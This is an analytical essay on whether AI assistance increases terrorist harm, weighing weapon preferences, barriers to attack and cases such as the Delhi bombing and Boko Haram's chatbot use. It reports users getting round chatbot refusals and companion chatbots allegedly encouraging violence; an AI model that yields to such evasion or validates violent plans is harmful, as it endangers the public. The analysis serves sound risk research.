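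Research on guns and bombs also suggests that preferences differ from group to group. *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2007) examined a random sample of incidents and found significant differences in how groups used weapons technology. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2017) argues that a group's goals and size help explain how much it relies on guns or bombs. This makes it risky to infer what one kind of attacker would do from what attackers do on average.

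### Would cheaper expertise change the choice?

The main objection to premise 2 is that past attackers chose their methods when expertise was hard to get, and AI could make it easy to get.

Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the Tokyo sarin attack, is the strongest case for the objection. Byman and Subrahmanian note that it had numerous scientists and engineers, sought biological weapons and had limited success in making weapons. So at least one group with expertise did choose exotic weapons. But a group that wants such weapons has a reason to recruit scientists, and we can't tell from one example whether Aum pursued exotic weapons because it had experts or recruited experts because it wanted the weapons. Either way, having experts was not enough for it to cause a catastrophe.

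The anthrax letters of 2001 fit the objection better in this respect. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax at a US Army laboratory. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, he had learned to work with anthrax for his job, long before the attack, and then used the weapon he knew best.

Al-Qaeda wanted both conventional attacks and exotic weapons. It invested heavily in chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s and may have developed workable chemical devices, but it never demonstrated a serious ability to use such weapons. It killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners instead. Byman and Subrahmanian describe that plot as a new combination of two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

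Al-Qaeda was interested in exotic weapons, but its major attacks did not reveal this. That supports the objection that a group's record can hide attacks it wanted to carry out but found too difficult. It also shows that an ambitious group can find simple methods adequate for killing on a very large scale. According to Sandler, many terrorism experts were already arguing in 2002 that governments should worry more about conventional attacks than about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Events over the next two decades mostly supported their view, but expertise remained hard to acquire during that time.

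Attackers can take up a new technology once it becomes cheap, as Islamic State did with drones. The group built its drone programme without a state sponsor and used it for surveillance, bombing and propaganda footage. Broekaert and Clarke describe the usual path of adoption as flawed early trials, refinement aided by better commercial products, a sharp rise in effective use, and finally countermeasures. Anyone forecasting the group's methods from earlier attack data would have missed its use of drones.

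Still, a drone carrying an ordinary explosive is a conventional weapon. The groups moved from one accessible method to another, as Cronin's account predicts, and they could buy most of what they needed. Easy access to expertise wouldn't by itself make a pathogen or a nerve agent as accessible. Groups also don't adopt every technology that analysts worry about. Analysts have long discussed terrorists using self-driving cars to deliver explosives, but Broekaert and Clarke report that this has not happened yet.

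Easier access to expertise would help attackers with conventional weapons too. Broekaert and Clarke report that Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A lack of expertise thus limited one of the group's ordinary methods. An AI adviser that supplied some of that expertise might have improved the group's bombs rather than leading it to try exotic weapons.

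There is a little direct evidence of what extremists want from AI. On a chat server run by Islamic State, Broekaert and Clarke found supporters discussing drones and trying chatbots for guidance on explosives and code for cyberattacks. The examples they describe don't include biological weapons. This fits premise 2 but is weak support for it, because someone serious about a pathogen would have good reason not to mention it there.

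### People with no supporters to lose

Attackers who have no supporters aren't restrained by the fear of alienating them. Byman and Subrahmanian think cults and nihilistic individuals pose a greater danger of biological terrorism than ordinary terrorist groups do. The FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", whose goals come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse. Byman and Subrahmanian say many of them want mass casualties and care little about the wider harm.

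Such a person may be attracted to a weapon because it can't be confined to a particular enemy. The consequences of failure also matter less, since someone acting alone has no network to expose and may not expect to survive. That leaves difficulty and imitation as the main reasons to choose simple methods, and easier access to expertise would reduce only the difficulty.

So far, these attackers seem to use the same weapons as other attackers. Zoschak and Keneally's American count, which included killers from violent online subcultures, listed only conventional weapons. Nihilistic attackers may like these weapons, since guns are familiar and previous killers have made them famous. Or they might use something worse if they knew how. The count is equally consistent with both explanations. No one has yet deliberately tested what such people would choose if they had easy access to expertise, though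 AI companies may now be doing so in effect.

### Which preferences are likely to last

Groups that depend on a population's support have the most durable preference for simple methods. They are reluctant to start an epidemic because of their aims, which better advice wouldn't change. They are much less attached to particular conventional weapons, as the spread of drones shows, and some might use a chemical weapon if it became reliable.

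People who attack alone with whatever is at hand will probably also keep doing so, but for a different reason. Someone who picks up a kitchen knife usually hasn't considered a nerve agent and rejected it as too difficult. Even if a nerve agent attack became somewhat easier, it would still be far more trouble than using a knife.

The preference for simple methods is weakest among people who want mass death and have no supporters to restrain them, whether they belong to a cult or act alone. It is also weak in organisations that have already tried to get exotic weapons, as al-Qaeda did. These attackers may use simple methods as a fallback, and would have reason to abandon them if they could get something deadlier.

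Premise 2 is therefore probably true of most attackers, so we can expect conventional attacks to remain far more common. But the danger from exotic weapons could still grow, because a few exceptions could increase it without noticeably changing the overall mix of methods. In the invented example, AI quadrupled the expected deaths from exotic attacks, even though they still made up less than 0.2 percent of all attempts.

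## What stops a would-be attacker, and which barriers AI could lower

Even if attackers keep using simple methods, AI adds to the harm only if something now holds them back and AI weakens it (premise 4). People who doubt this premise point out that anyone can already drive a car or pick up a knife, while those who accept it point to the many plots that collapsed because the plotters were incompetent. The two groups have in mind different attacks, with different barriers.

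### Seven barriers

A would-be attacker can fail for at least seven reasons. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of what advice from an AI system could change.

| Barrier | What the person may lack | What AI advice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | The will to kill, and to keep going | Possibly a little, in either direction |
| Knowledge | Facts and instructions that someone could write down | A lot |
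| Tacit knowledge | Skill that comes only from practice | Some |
| Materials | Weapons, supplies and money | Little |
| Planning | A workable order of events | A fair amount |
| Secrecy | The ability to avoid notice | Some, in either direction |
| Composure | The ability to act under stress | Very little |

Brobst, in Breaking Defense, names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failed terrorist attacks, and he expects that better access to information will overcome them. Byman and Subrahmanian blame similar failings but conclude that AI cannot eliminate them. These positions are closer than they look, because AI could reduce these failings without eliminating them. How much it could help depends on the kind of incompetence, since a chatbot can find a mistake in a schedule but can do little for someone who panics.

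AI could make plots easier or harder to keep secret. A plotter who needed advice once had to ask another person, who might be an informant. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the adaptability of a human mentor with the security of working alone. But chatbot conversations can leave records. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, notes that terrorists who use generative AI may give the authorities advance warning or evidence. Which effect is larger depends partly on what AI companies monitor and report.

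Conversation with an AI helps an attacker least with materials and composure, since the attacker still has to obtain the weapon and use it. Kempkey and colleagues think materials could become easier to obtain as AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, gain access to purchasing platforms and robots. They judge that agents are furthest from being able to carry out the attack itself.

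### Instructions and practice

The terrorism researcher Michael Kenney uses two Greek words to distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. *Techne* is technical knowledge that a manual can set out step by step and that applies everywhere. *Métis* is practical skill that people gain only by doing, and it is often local, so what works in one city may fail in another. Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police officers and intelligence analysts, and reported the results in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010).

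He found that militants were often short of métis, even those with combat experience. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the September 11 hijackers, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda originally meant them to be pilots. But they struggled even to rent an apartment in southern California, let alone learn English and train as pilots. Al-Qaeda gave the pilots' role to men who had lived in Germany for years and knew how to get by in the West.

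People who are hiding have to rehearse an attack to become competent, but rehearsing exposes them to the police and to suspicious neighbours. Kenney reports that some trainers responded by letting students use live weapons only on the last day, which protected the group but left the students with little practice. In *Beyond the Internet*, a journal article from the same year, Kenney (2010) concluded that the internet spreads technical knowledge (techne) well but is not particularly useful for passing on experience. That would help explain why, as Kempkey and colleagues observe, sophisticated attacks did not surge even though anyone could get bomb-making manuals for decades.

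Kenney's argument was about an internet of documents and videos, and a reader can't ask a manual why something has gone wrong. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that an advanced AI model may be able to explain this, and that this removes one of the main obstacles for people working alone. (Klempner works for Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, so he has a commercial interest in the risk.) Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, similarly contrasts a manual with a coach in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

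If AI advice halved the number of trials a plotter needed, it would lower two barriers, the need for tacit knowledge and the risk of exposure. It would remove neither, because the plotter would still have to run the remaining trials, and each could fail or attract attention. AI can help more with the local knowledge that Kenney counts as métis. Chatbots now routinely translate leases and explain how to rent an apartment. But that would mostly help people sent from abroad, since those who attack the country they grew up in, as the London bombers of 2005 did, already have this knowledge.

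Islamic State has already tried remote coaching with human coaches. Its members in Syria and Iraq used encrypted messaging apps to advise sympathisers in the West whom they had never met. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, called this a game changer and argued that the coaches gave focus to the undisciplined zeal of potential attackers. Yet in the seven coached plots that researchers identified in the United States in 2015 and 2016, the only people killed were some of the plotters. In India, a group failed to make a bomb even though its coach had arranged materials and sent a video.

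The terrorism researcher Rueben Dass told DW that lone attackers have to some extent turned to chatbots for the support that these coaches used to give. In five of the seven American plots, an FBI informant or undercover agent was also in touch with the plotter. Informants and agents would find it harder to reach plotters who used a chatbot and never looked for a human adviser. But many of the people being coached were troubled, careless or inept, and chatbot users would often have the same weaknesses.

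### The most that help with one step can add

A simple model shows how much difference it makes to lower one barrier and leave the others in place. Anterola and colleagues treat a cyberattack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and the same model fits a physical attack. Let p₁ be the chance that an attacker completes the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the next one after that, and so on. Then

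**success rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

If AI makes one step certain and changes nothing else, that step's probability of success rises from p to 1, which multiplies the overall success rate by 1/p. Imperfect help multiplies it by less.

Here are three attacks with invented numbers. They differ in how hard the step is that AI helps with.

| | Easy step | Fairly hard step | Very hard step |
|---|---|---|---|
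| Chance of completing the step | 95% | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of completing all the others | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Success rate without AI | 47.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with perfect help | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Success rate multiplied by | 1.05 | 5 | 100 |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 25 | 400 | 99 |

In this example, help with the very hard step multiplies the success rate by 100, which is by far the largest ratio. Help with the fairly hard step multiplies it by only five but adds the most successes, because the attack with the very hard step starts with such a low success rate and its remaining steps are also hard. An attack with only an easy step to improve would need 16 times as many attempts as the attack with the fairly hard step to gain as many successes.

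AI could help with more than one step of an attack. If two steps have 50 and 40 percent chances of success, perfecting both makes the attack five times as likely to succeed, while perfecting only one makes it at most 2.5 times as likely.

The gain can be smaller than 1/p, because an attacker may have more than one way to get past a step. If either of two independent ways will do and each works half the time, at least one works 75 percent of the time. Perfecting one of them raises that to 100 percent, a gain of a third rather than a doubling.

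The gain also shrinks if people who are bad at one step tend to be bad at the others, which Anterola and colleagues leave out of their model. Suppose 20 of 100 plotters are competent. These 20 always complete a technical step, and half of them go on to succeed, which makes 10 successes. The other 80 always fail at the technical step. If AI gets all 80 past it but only one in ten of them goes on to succeed, that adds 8 successes. Because the step had a 20 percent chance of success, the formula allows up to a fivefold gain, but successes rise only from 10 to 18.

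Real plotters probably resemble this group somewhat. Byman and Subrahmanian observe that untrained people frequently fail when they attempt an attack, and the people who most need technical advice are often untrained in everything else too. We should therefore expect the actual gain to be well below its ceiling of 1/p.

### Methods that leave room for help

Most adults in rich countries can already drive. If 95 percent of the people who attempted a vehicle ramming had all the skill it required, perfect instruction could raise their success rate by only about 5 percent. The same reasoning applies to stabbing. The 95 percent figure is a guess, but even at 80 percent the gain would be at most a quarter.

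This limit applies to the success rate, not the number of deaths. Most vehicle rammings in the Mineta record killed few people or nobody, but a handful killed dozens, so a typical ramming could become much deadlier. The record doesn't include what the drivers knew, so it can't show whether better planning, determination or luck made the worst attacks deadlier than the rest, or how much an adviser could have added.

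Premise 4 is more plausible for methods of middling difficulty, such as explosives and coordinated assaults, than for vehicle attacks. Many people who try these harder methods fail because they lack skill or planning, but a small group, and sometimes one person, can meet the other requirements. These methods aren't rare, and bombs have caused more terrorism deaths worldwide than any other weapon.

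But armed groups with experienced bomb-makers cause many of those deaths, and they have less need of a chatbot. AI would help such a group most when the group lacked one particular piece of knowledge. Brobst gives an example in which militants in Africa capture a heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, and use AI to translate the manual. They already have the people, the resolve and the weapon, and lack only knowledge that is already written down. This fits the model well because the other steps are no longer in doubt.

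The scenario is hypothetical, but the groups it describes cause nearly all terrorism deaths, so a small improvement in their abilities could lead to more deaths than a large one among lone attackers in the West. Byman and Subrahmanian likewise think that small gains matter where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks. Poor internet access is a weak obstacle for an organised group because only a few members need a connection, even in countries where most people are offline. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* reports that only 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique were online in 2025.

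### Two pairs of attacks

Brobst mainly argues that AI could make attacks deadlier, and he supports this by comparing two pairs of past attacks. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, while the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed five by his count, three of them in the bombing itself. The 2015 Paris attacks killed 130 people, while the San Bernardino shooting that year killed 14. He attributes the gaps largely to differences in knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

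He says the Oklahoma City attackers learned from military training, weapons manuals and a novel, while the Boston bombers used instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine. He thinks the Oklahoma City attack was deadlier because the attackers had better access to information. But military training is largely practice, which a chatbot can't provide. The manuals and the novel were in print before most households had the internet. The Boston bombers could have found far more information in 2013 than anyone could in 1995, so they probably didn't lack access to it.

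Easier access could still have mattered, because a chatbot might have led the Boston bombers to material they never looked for or couldn't follow. But the comparison between the two bombings doesn't provide evidence for that prediction. The plots also differed in preparation, materials and circumstances, so nobody can isolate the effect of knowledge from this one pair.

The Paris attacks killed about nine times as many people as the San Bernardino shooting, largely because there were more attackers. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting, whereas Islamic State sent a team of about ten men to Paris. The number of deaths per attacker was only about twice as high in Paris (13 compared with 7). An AI adviser might help people coordinate, but it cannot provide eight more people who are willing to die, or the organisation that recruited and trained them.

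Brobst also knew how many people had died when he picked his pairs. Other pairs suggest the opposite. Kenney compares the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the petty criminals who carried out the London bombings of 2005, which killed 56 people, including the four bombers. The doctors had far more formal education but lacked skill in making bombs. The answer depends heavily on the choice of pair, and neither example shows that knowledge is decisive or that it is useless.

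A weaker form of his argument could still hold, because the gaps are so large that even a small part of one would matter. If knowledge that AI can supply accounted for a tenth of the difference between Boston and Oklahoma City, an attack like the one in Boston would kill about 21 people instead of five. The comparison shows that conventional attacks can become much deadlier, but not whether that knowledge accounts for a tenth of the difference, half of it or none.

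### Why easy attacks are rare

Hundreds of millions of people have the skill to carry out a ramming or stabbing and hardly any of them do, so lack of skill can't be what prevents most of these attacks. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* counts 208 terrorists who killed at least one person on American soil between 1975 and 2025, or about four a year in a country of more than 200 million people. That leaves out attackers who killed nobody and killers with no political aim, but Zoschak and Keneally's broader American count for 2025 was still only 74 attacks and plots.

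Days after a failed car bombing in Times Square, the security writer Bruce Schneier gave three explanations for the scarcity of attacks in *Where Are All the Terrorist Attacks?* (2010). Plots are harder to organise than films suggest, there are very few terrorists, and small attacks no longer impressed al-Qaeda's supporters after September 11. The third explanation now looks weak, because jihadists have since carried out many stabbings and rammings. The first applies mainly to groups, and Schneier says that terrorism is easy for a loner who wants to "go out with a bang". For simple attacks by people acting alone, the remaining explanation is that few people are willing to carry them out.

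Police stop many attacks, including nearly half of the cases in both the European and the American counts for 2025, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason attacks are rare. If all of those plots had been carried out, the number of completed attacks would only roughly double, and it would still be tiny compared with the number of people able to commit one. This suggests a shortage of people who want to attack, though policing may also deter some who never start a plot, and they don't appear in any dataset.

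Even extremists rarely attack anyone. The online analysis *How big are risks from non-state actors?* estimated rates of terrorism for several political and religious groups in Britain and the United States. Many were below one per million, and some were below one per ten million. Attacks were also fairly rare in groups defined partly by the belief that violence is sometimes justified. Many people probably talk about violence for each one who commits it, according to the analysis.

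The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* that most terrorists are not trying very hard to cause harm. Terrorist organisations know of cheap and damaging methods but rarely use them. Hardly any achieve their political goals, and one study he cites found that 4 percent of 648 groups obtained their strategic demands. He concludes that people join mainly for friendship, status and a sense of belonging. In a companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, he adds that terrorists tend to choose difficult methods such as bombings over easier ones and to prepare poorly.

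If he is right, telling such people about a more effective method would often change nothing, because effectiveness was never their priority. But his evidence comes mostly from members of organisations. It fits lone attackers less well, because they have no comrades to impress, although some may want the approval of an online community. Klempner cites a study of lone attackers and plotters between 1990 and 2012 in which 53 percent were socially isolated.

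Klempner argues, against both Schneier and Gwern, that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, because planning and carrying out an attack takes expertise and wanting to do harm doesn't. The disagreement is largely due to the different methods they consider. Klempner is concerned with explosives and exotic weapons, which require skills that few people have. Schneier's puzzle is about attacks that almost anyone could commit, so a lack of motivation can limit those even if a lack of capability limits the harder ones.

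### Whether a chatbot can strengthen resolve

For the simplest attacks, premise 4 therefore depends mostly on resolve. This barrier is unusually important because the limit of 1/p leaves so much room for attempts to increase. If one adult in a million attempts an attack each year, p is 0.000001, and the number of attempts could rise by a factor of up to a million. In an imaginary country with 50 million adults, that rate means 50 attempts a year. If chatbots pushed ten more people into violence, attempts would rise by 20 percent, four times the gain that perfect driving lessons could achieve in the earlier example. If chatbots also talked ten people out of it, the total would stay the same.

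Byman and Subrahmanian think AI's most socially significant effect on terrorism may come through personal influence. People often become extremists through friends, relatives or recruiters, and some people now use chatbots as companions. An extremist chatbot could act as a recruiter or confidant, confirming a person's grievances and encouraging commitment over a long period. A man who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend.

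Such cases don't show that the chatbot caused the attempt. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI creating more terrorists. But she thinks AI can speed up a person's path to violence by validating grievances or encouraging existing beliefs. Byman and Subrahmanian note that most isolated people never become terrorists and that exposure to extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself.

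*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more sceptical. It describes radicalisation as a messy process that depends on human relationships, and finds that nobody has yet shown how to automate it. Research on communication suggests that people resist persuasion, ignore most messages and interpret the rest through what they already believe. Extremists also compete for attention with everyone else using AI to produce material. Jihadists in particular may not accept an algorithm as a religious authority.

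These are strong reasons to doubt that AI propaganda will convert large numbers of people, but they apply less to a long private conversation with someone who is already angry. A chatbot can respond to that person's own beliefs and doesn't have to compete for attention in the same way. The effect also wouldn't need to be large, because doubling a rate of one in a million requires influencing only one more person in a million. Research showing that persuasion has small average effects can't rule that out.

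The effect would also be hard to detect in attack statistics. With about four lethal terrorists a year in the United States, a 25 percent increase would mean one more a year, and ordinary variation could hide that for a long time. The few known cases that support the effect and the lack of a visible rise that counts against it are therefore both weak evidence. Kempkey and colleagues, writing about catastrophic terrorism, call a near-term increase in attempts a "realistic possibility", a British intelligence term for a chance of roughly 40 to 50 percent. They think motivation and organisational capacity will still limit who tries.

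AI might also create motives in people who never ask a chatbot about violence. *Beyond Misuse*, another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that AI is changing work, institutions and relationships in ways that could produce grievances and then political violence. Under premise 3, deaths from that violence would count toward AI's share of the harm. But they wouldn't result from misuse of a model, and chatbot safeguards such as refusals couldn't prevent them.

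Resolve also matters after a plot has begun. Klempner argues that setbacks make plotters give up, and that AI keeps them going by helping them solve each problem before it leads to another. This is plausible, and it would affect long projects much more than short ones. If a plotter has a 20 percent chance of giving up at each setback, and AI help cuts that to 10 percent, the share of plotters who persist through a project with ten setbacks more than triples, from about 11 percent to 35 percent. In an attack with one setback, the share rises by only an eighth, from 80 to 90 percent.

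AI that helps people persist would therefore do little for someone who drives into a crowd on impulse and more for someone who spends months trying to build a bomb. Researchers don't know how much more, because they rarely learn about plots that people abandon. A long project also gives the plotter more time to have second thoughts and the police more time to notice. Schneier thinks people who plan for a long time or involve many others are more likely to get caught. A chatbot could reduce the need for accomplices, but a plotter it kept from giving up would also be at risk of arrest for longer.

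## What AI did in known plots and attacks

Journalists who report that an attacker used AI can mean different things. Some attackers asked a chatbot about explosives, one confided in a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and one wore smart glasses. Sorting such cases into four grades of AI involvement makes them easier to compare.

1. *Use*: the attacker used an AI system in connection with the attack.
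2. *Substitution*: AI did something useful for the attacker, but a web search or another ordinary tool would have done it about as well.
3. *Contribution*: AI supplied something the attacker lacked and would not otherwise have obtained, such as knowledge, a workable plan or encouragement.
4. *Changed outcome*: without AI, the attack would not have happened or would have done less harm.

Under premise 3, AI's share of the harm grows only when its help changes the outcome. AI can contribute to a plot without changing its outcome, since a plotter can get good advice and still fail for some other reason. But if many plotters get good advice, a few will succeed because of it.

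It is hard to tell whether AI contributed to a plot or only replaced another source of help, because the answer depends on whether the attacker would have found the same help without AI or given up looking.

The table gives each of seven cases the highest grade that public evidence supports. The true grades could be higher, because the public rarely sees the conversations with the AI.

| Case | People killed, besides the attacker | Reported role of AI | Highest grade supported |
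|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | 0 | Companion chatbot encouraged the attacker | Use, possibly contribution |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | 14 | Smart glasses recorded the area beforehand | Substitution at most |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | 0 | ChatGPT answered questions about explosives | Substitution |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | 0 | Chatbot research on explosives (alleged) | Substitution |
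| Pirkkala, May 2025 | 0 | ChatGPT helped with a manifesto and preparations | Substitution |
| Delhi, November 2025 | At least 12 | ChatGPT research on explosives (alleged) | Substitution |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8 | Attacker planned and imagined violence in chats | Use, possibly more |

### Two attacks on New Year's Day

Early on January 1, 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Later that morning, another man shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion injured several people, but no one else died.

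The New Orleans driver had scouted the French Quarter by recording it with Meta smart glasses. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Islamic State group activity in the US in 2025* (2026), he also wore them during the attack but didn't activate them. Such glasses can include an AI assistant, but no investigator has reported that he consulted one. A phone or a small camera could have made the same recordings, so AI was at most a substitute for these tools, and arguably he didn't use AI at all. He also had a gun and tried to use explosives, but all 14 victims died in the ramming.

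In Las Vegas, police said the man had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available online and had warned against illegal activity. The man was a serving Special Forces soldier, so he probably depended less on outside advice than most people would.

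The use of AI was clearer in the attack that killed only the attacker than in the one that killed 14 people, where AI did almost nothing. Two attacks are too few to establish a pattern, but a count of the victims killed in "cases involving AI" that day would be 14, all from the attack in which AI hardly mattered.

New Orleans is also the closest of these cases to an AI-assisted vehicle ramming, but no one has shown that a driver in any of them used a chatbot to plan a ramming. This is only weak evidence that a chatbot adds little to such a simple attack. A ramming takes so little planning that investigators may find few traces of it, and they have little reason to publicise a few routine questions to a chatbot.

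### Questions about explosives

In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The following month, federal prosecutors charged an alleged accomplice and wrote in their complaint that the bomber had used an AI chat application to research explosives. They also alleged that the accomplice had shipped him a large amount of bomb-making material and stayed at his home, where the two ran experiments. If that is true, a human partner helped the bomber with materials and practice, which are harder to get from a chatbot than facts are. The chatbot was probably one of several sources he read.

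In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, the security consultant David Wells (2025) describes a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York in June 2025. The man claimed he had "used AI" to help make it. This is weak evidence, because a suspect may mention AI to boast or to seem less responsible, and the claim doesn't reveal what the AI told him.

The Delhi bombing in November 2025 was far deadlier. A car exploded near the Red Fort and killed at least 12 people. India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet in May 2026. According to reports cited in Byman and Subrahmanian's brief for CSIS, the charge sheet alleges that the principal accused, whom investigators link to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism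 also concluded that the group had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT.

The charge sheet's allegations, even if true, don't establish that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. YouTube evidently provided some of the same information. The passage that Byman and Subrahmanian quote is about a rocket, but the explosion was in a car, so the passage doesn't show that ChatGPT's answers had anything to do with the bomb that killed people. Complete chat logs might show a connection.

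### Encouragement, manifestos and fantasies

Other attackers used chatbots mainly for conversation or writing. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A British court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the Replika app, and that it responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin. In October 2023, the court sentenced him to nine years.

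Chail could get approval from a chatbot but not from a web search, so the chatbot was not simply a substitute for search. AI contributed if the chatbot gave him encouragement he otherwise lacked. But he was mentally ill, and before he began these conversations he had applied for military and police posts that might have brought him near the royal family. The chatbot didn't give him the idea, though it may have encouraged him to continue.

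In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. DW reports that he wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, and Wells says he also used AI to prepare for the attack. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) adds that he allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups, recorded the attack on Snapchat and asked for someone to save the video for him. The manifesto gave no political motive. He wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting".

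Help with a manifesto doesn't make a stabbing more dangerous to the people present. It could still matter to an attacker who wants an audience, and a better-written manifesto might attract more imitators. But earlier attackers wrote manifestos without AI, and this boy probably could have too.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) analysed the attacker's chats and found that the attacker had planned violence and role-played or imagined mass shootings in dozens of conversations, and had pushed past the chatbot's refusals.

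These conversations clearly count as use, but their effect is hard to judge. They may have strengthened the attacker's resolve, or the attacker may already have been determined and would otherwise have written the same fantasies in a diary. Unlike a diary, a chatbot responds, so its replies are the important evidence. The case that it contributed is much stronger if the replies added detail to the plan or treated it as reasonable than if they were mostly refusals. The block doesn't settle the question either, because a person who loses one account can still use another chatbot.

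The most extreme allegation comes from a father's lawsuit against Google. In *the handler was the app*, the former US counterterrorism official Dexter Ingram describes how the man's son, a 36-year-old from Florida, waited, armed, near Miami's airport in September 2025 for a truck that never came. The son killed himself three days later. The suit alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini had told him to intercept the truck and stage a catastrophic accident, and that he believed the chatbot was conscious, in love with him and held captive. Google says that Gemini told him repeatedly that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line.

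If the father's account is right, AI changed the outcome, because the man had no plan, group or ideology before the conversations. The court has not ruled on the father's account. Nobody else was hurt, but the case is relevant to whether chatbots can increase the number of attempts.

### What former Boko Haram members described

The most extensive evidence of AI use concerns an organisation, Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study of two rival Boko Haram factions, one of which belongs to the Islamic State network. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement ended in 2024.

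The former members said they had used most of the best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before attacks, they asked for help with explosive devices, weapons that didn't work and captured equipment they couldn't identify. They also asked about tactics during operations and afterwards reviewed what had gone wrong. The people Juelich interviewed closely resemble Brobst's hypothetical militants, who use AI to learn how to operate a captured machine gun.

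Both factions routinely used AI this way. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that each had dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people, and that foreign jihadists linked to Islamic State provided training, laptops and paid subscriptions. One training session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or an AI team and got answers back. When a chatbot refused to help, trained users often found a way around the refusal or tried another chatbot.

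Some of the testimony describes AI helping the group. One former member said its bombs became more powerful after it followed AI advice. Another said the group had learned to attack with fewer people after losing 60 of 200 fighters in one operation. These accounts fit the earlier argument that AI helps most when a capable group lacks only a particular piece of knowledge.

Fighters still had to practice what AI advised. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Yet the group's best-known project with AI involved a great deal of trial and error. Commanders asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across the trenches around army bases, an idea that one of them had taken from a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*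 reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Ingram writes that they then took the base. If both accounts are accurate, this is one of the best candidates for a case where AI changed the outcome, although the film and the training also contributed.

Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. But she seems to go further in a passage of her report quoted by ASIS International, where she describes several improvements that together enabled complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks at different sites, which no single improvement would have made possible. Because she didn't measure the improvements, this is an interpretation of what the members told her.

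Ingram points out that the study relies on testimony, with no server logs or forensic evidence. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and a commander who has heard that a tool is powerful may credit it with gains that came from experience or better supplies. But members of two rival factions described similar arrangements. They also said their factions had put money and people into AI over several years, which a group under military pressure is unlikely to do for something it finds useless.

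The AI use in the study dates mainly from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then, and Juelich didn't test whether the same methods would still work. The models have also become more capable, so the group could be getting more or less help now than its former members described.

Everything the former members said they did with AI was conventional. Some of them said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich treats this as a warning. But she told the Washington Examiner that the public debate about catastrophic weapons overlooks how extremist groups are actually using AI, which is to solve everyday problems. Her findings support premise 2 for an organised group that has access to capable chatbots but still uses bombs and guns.

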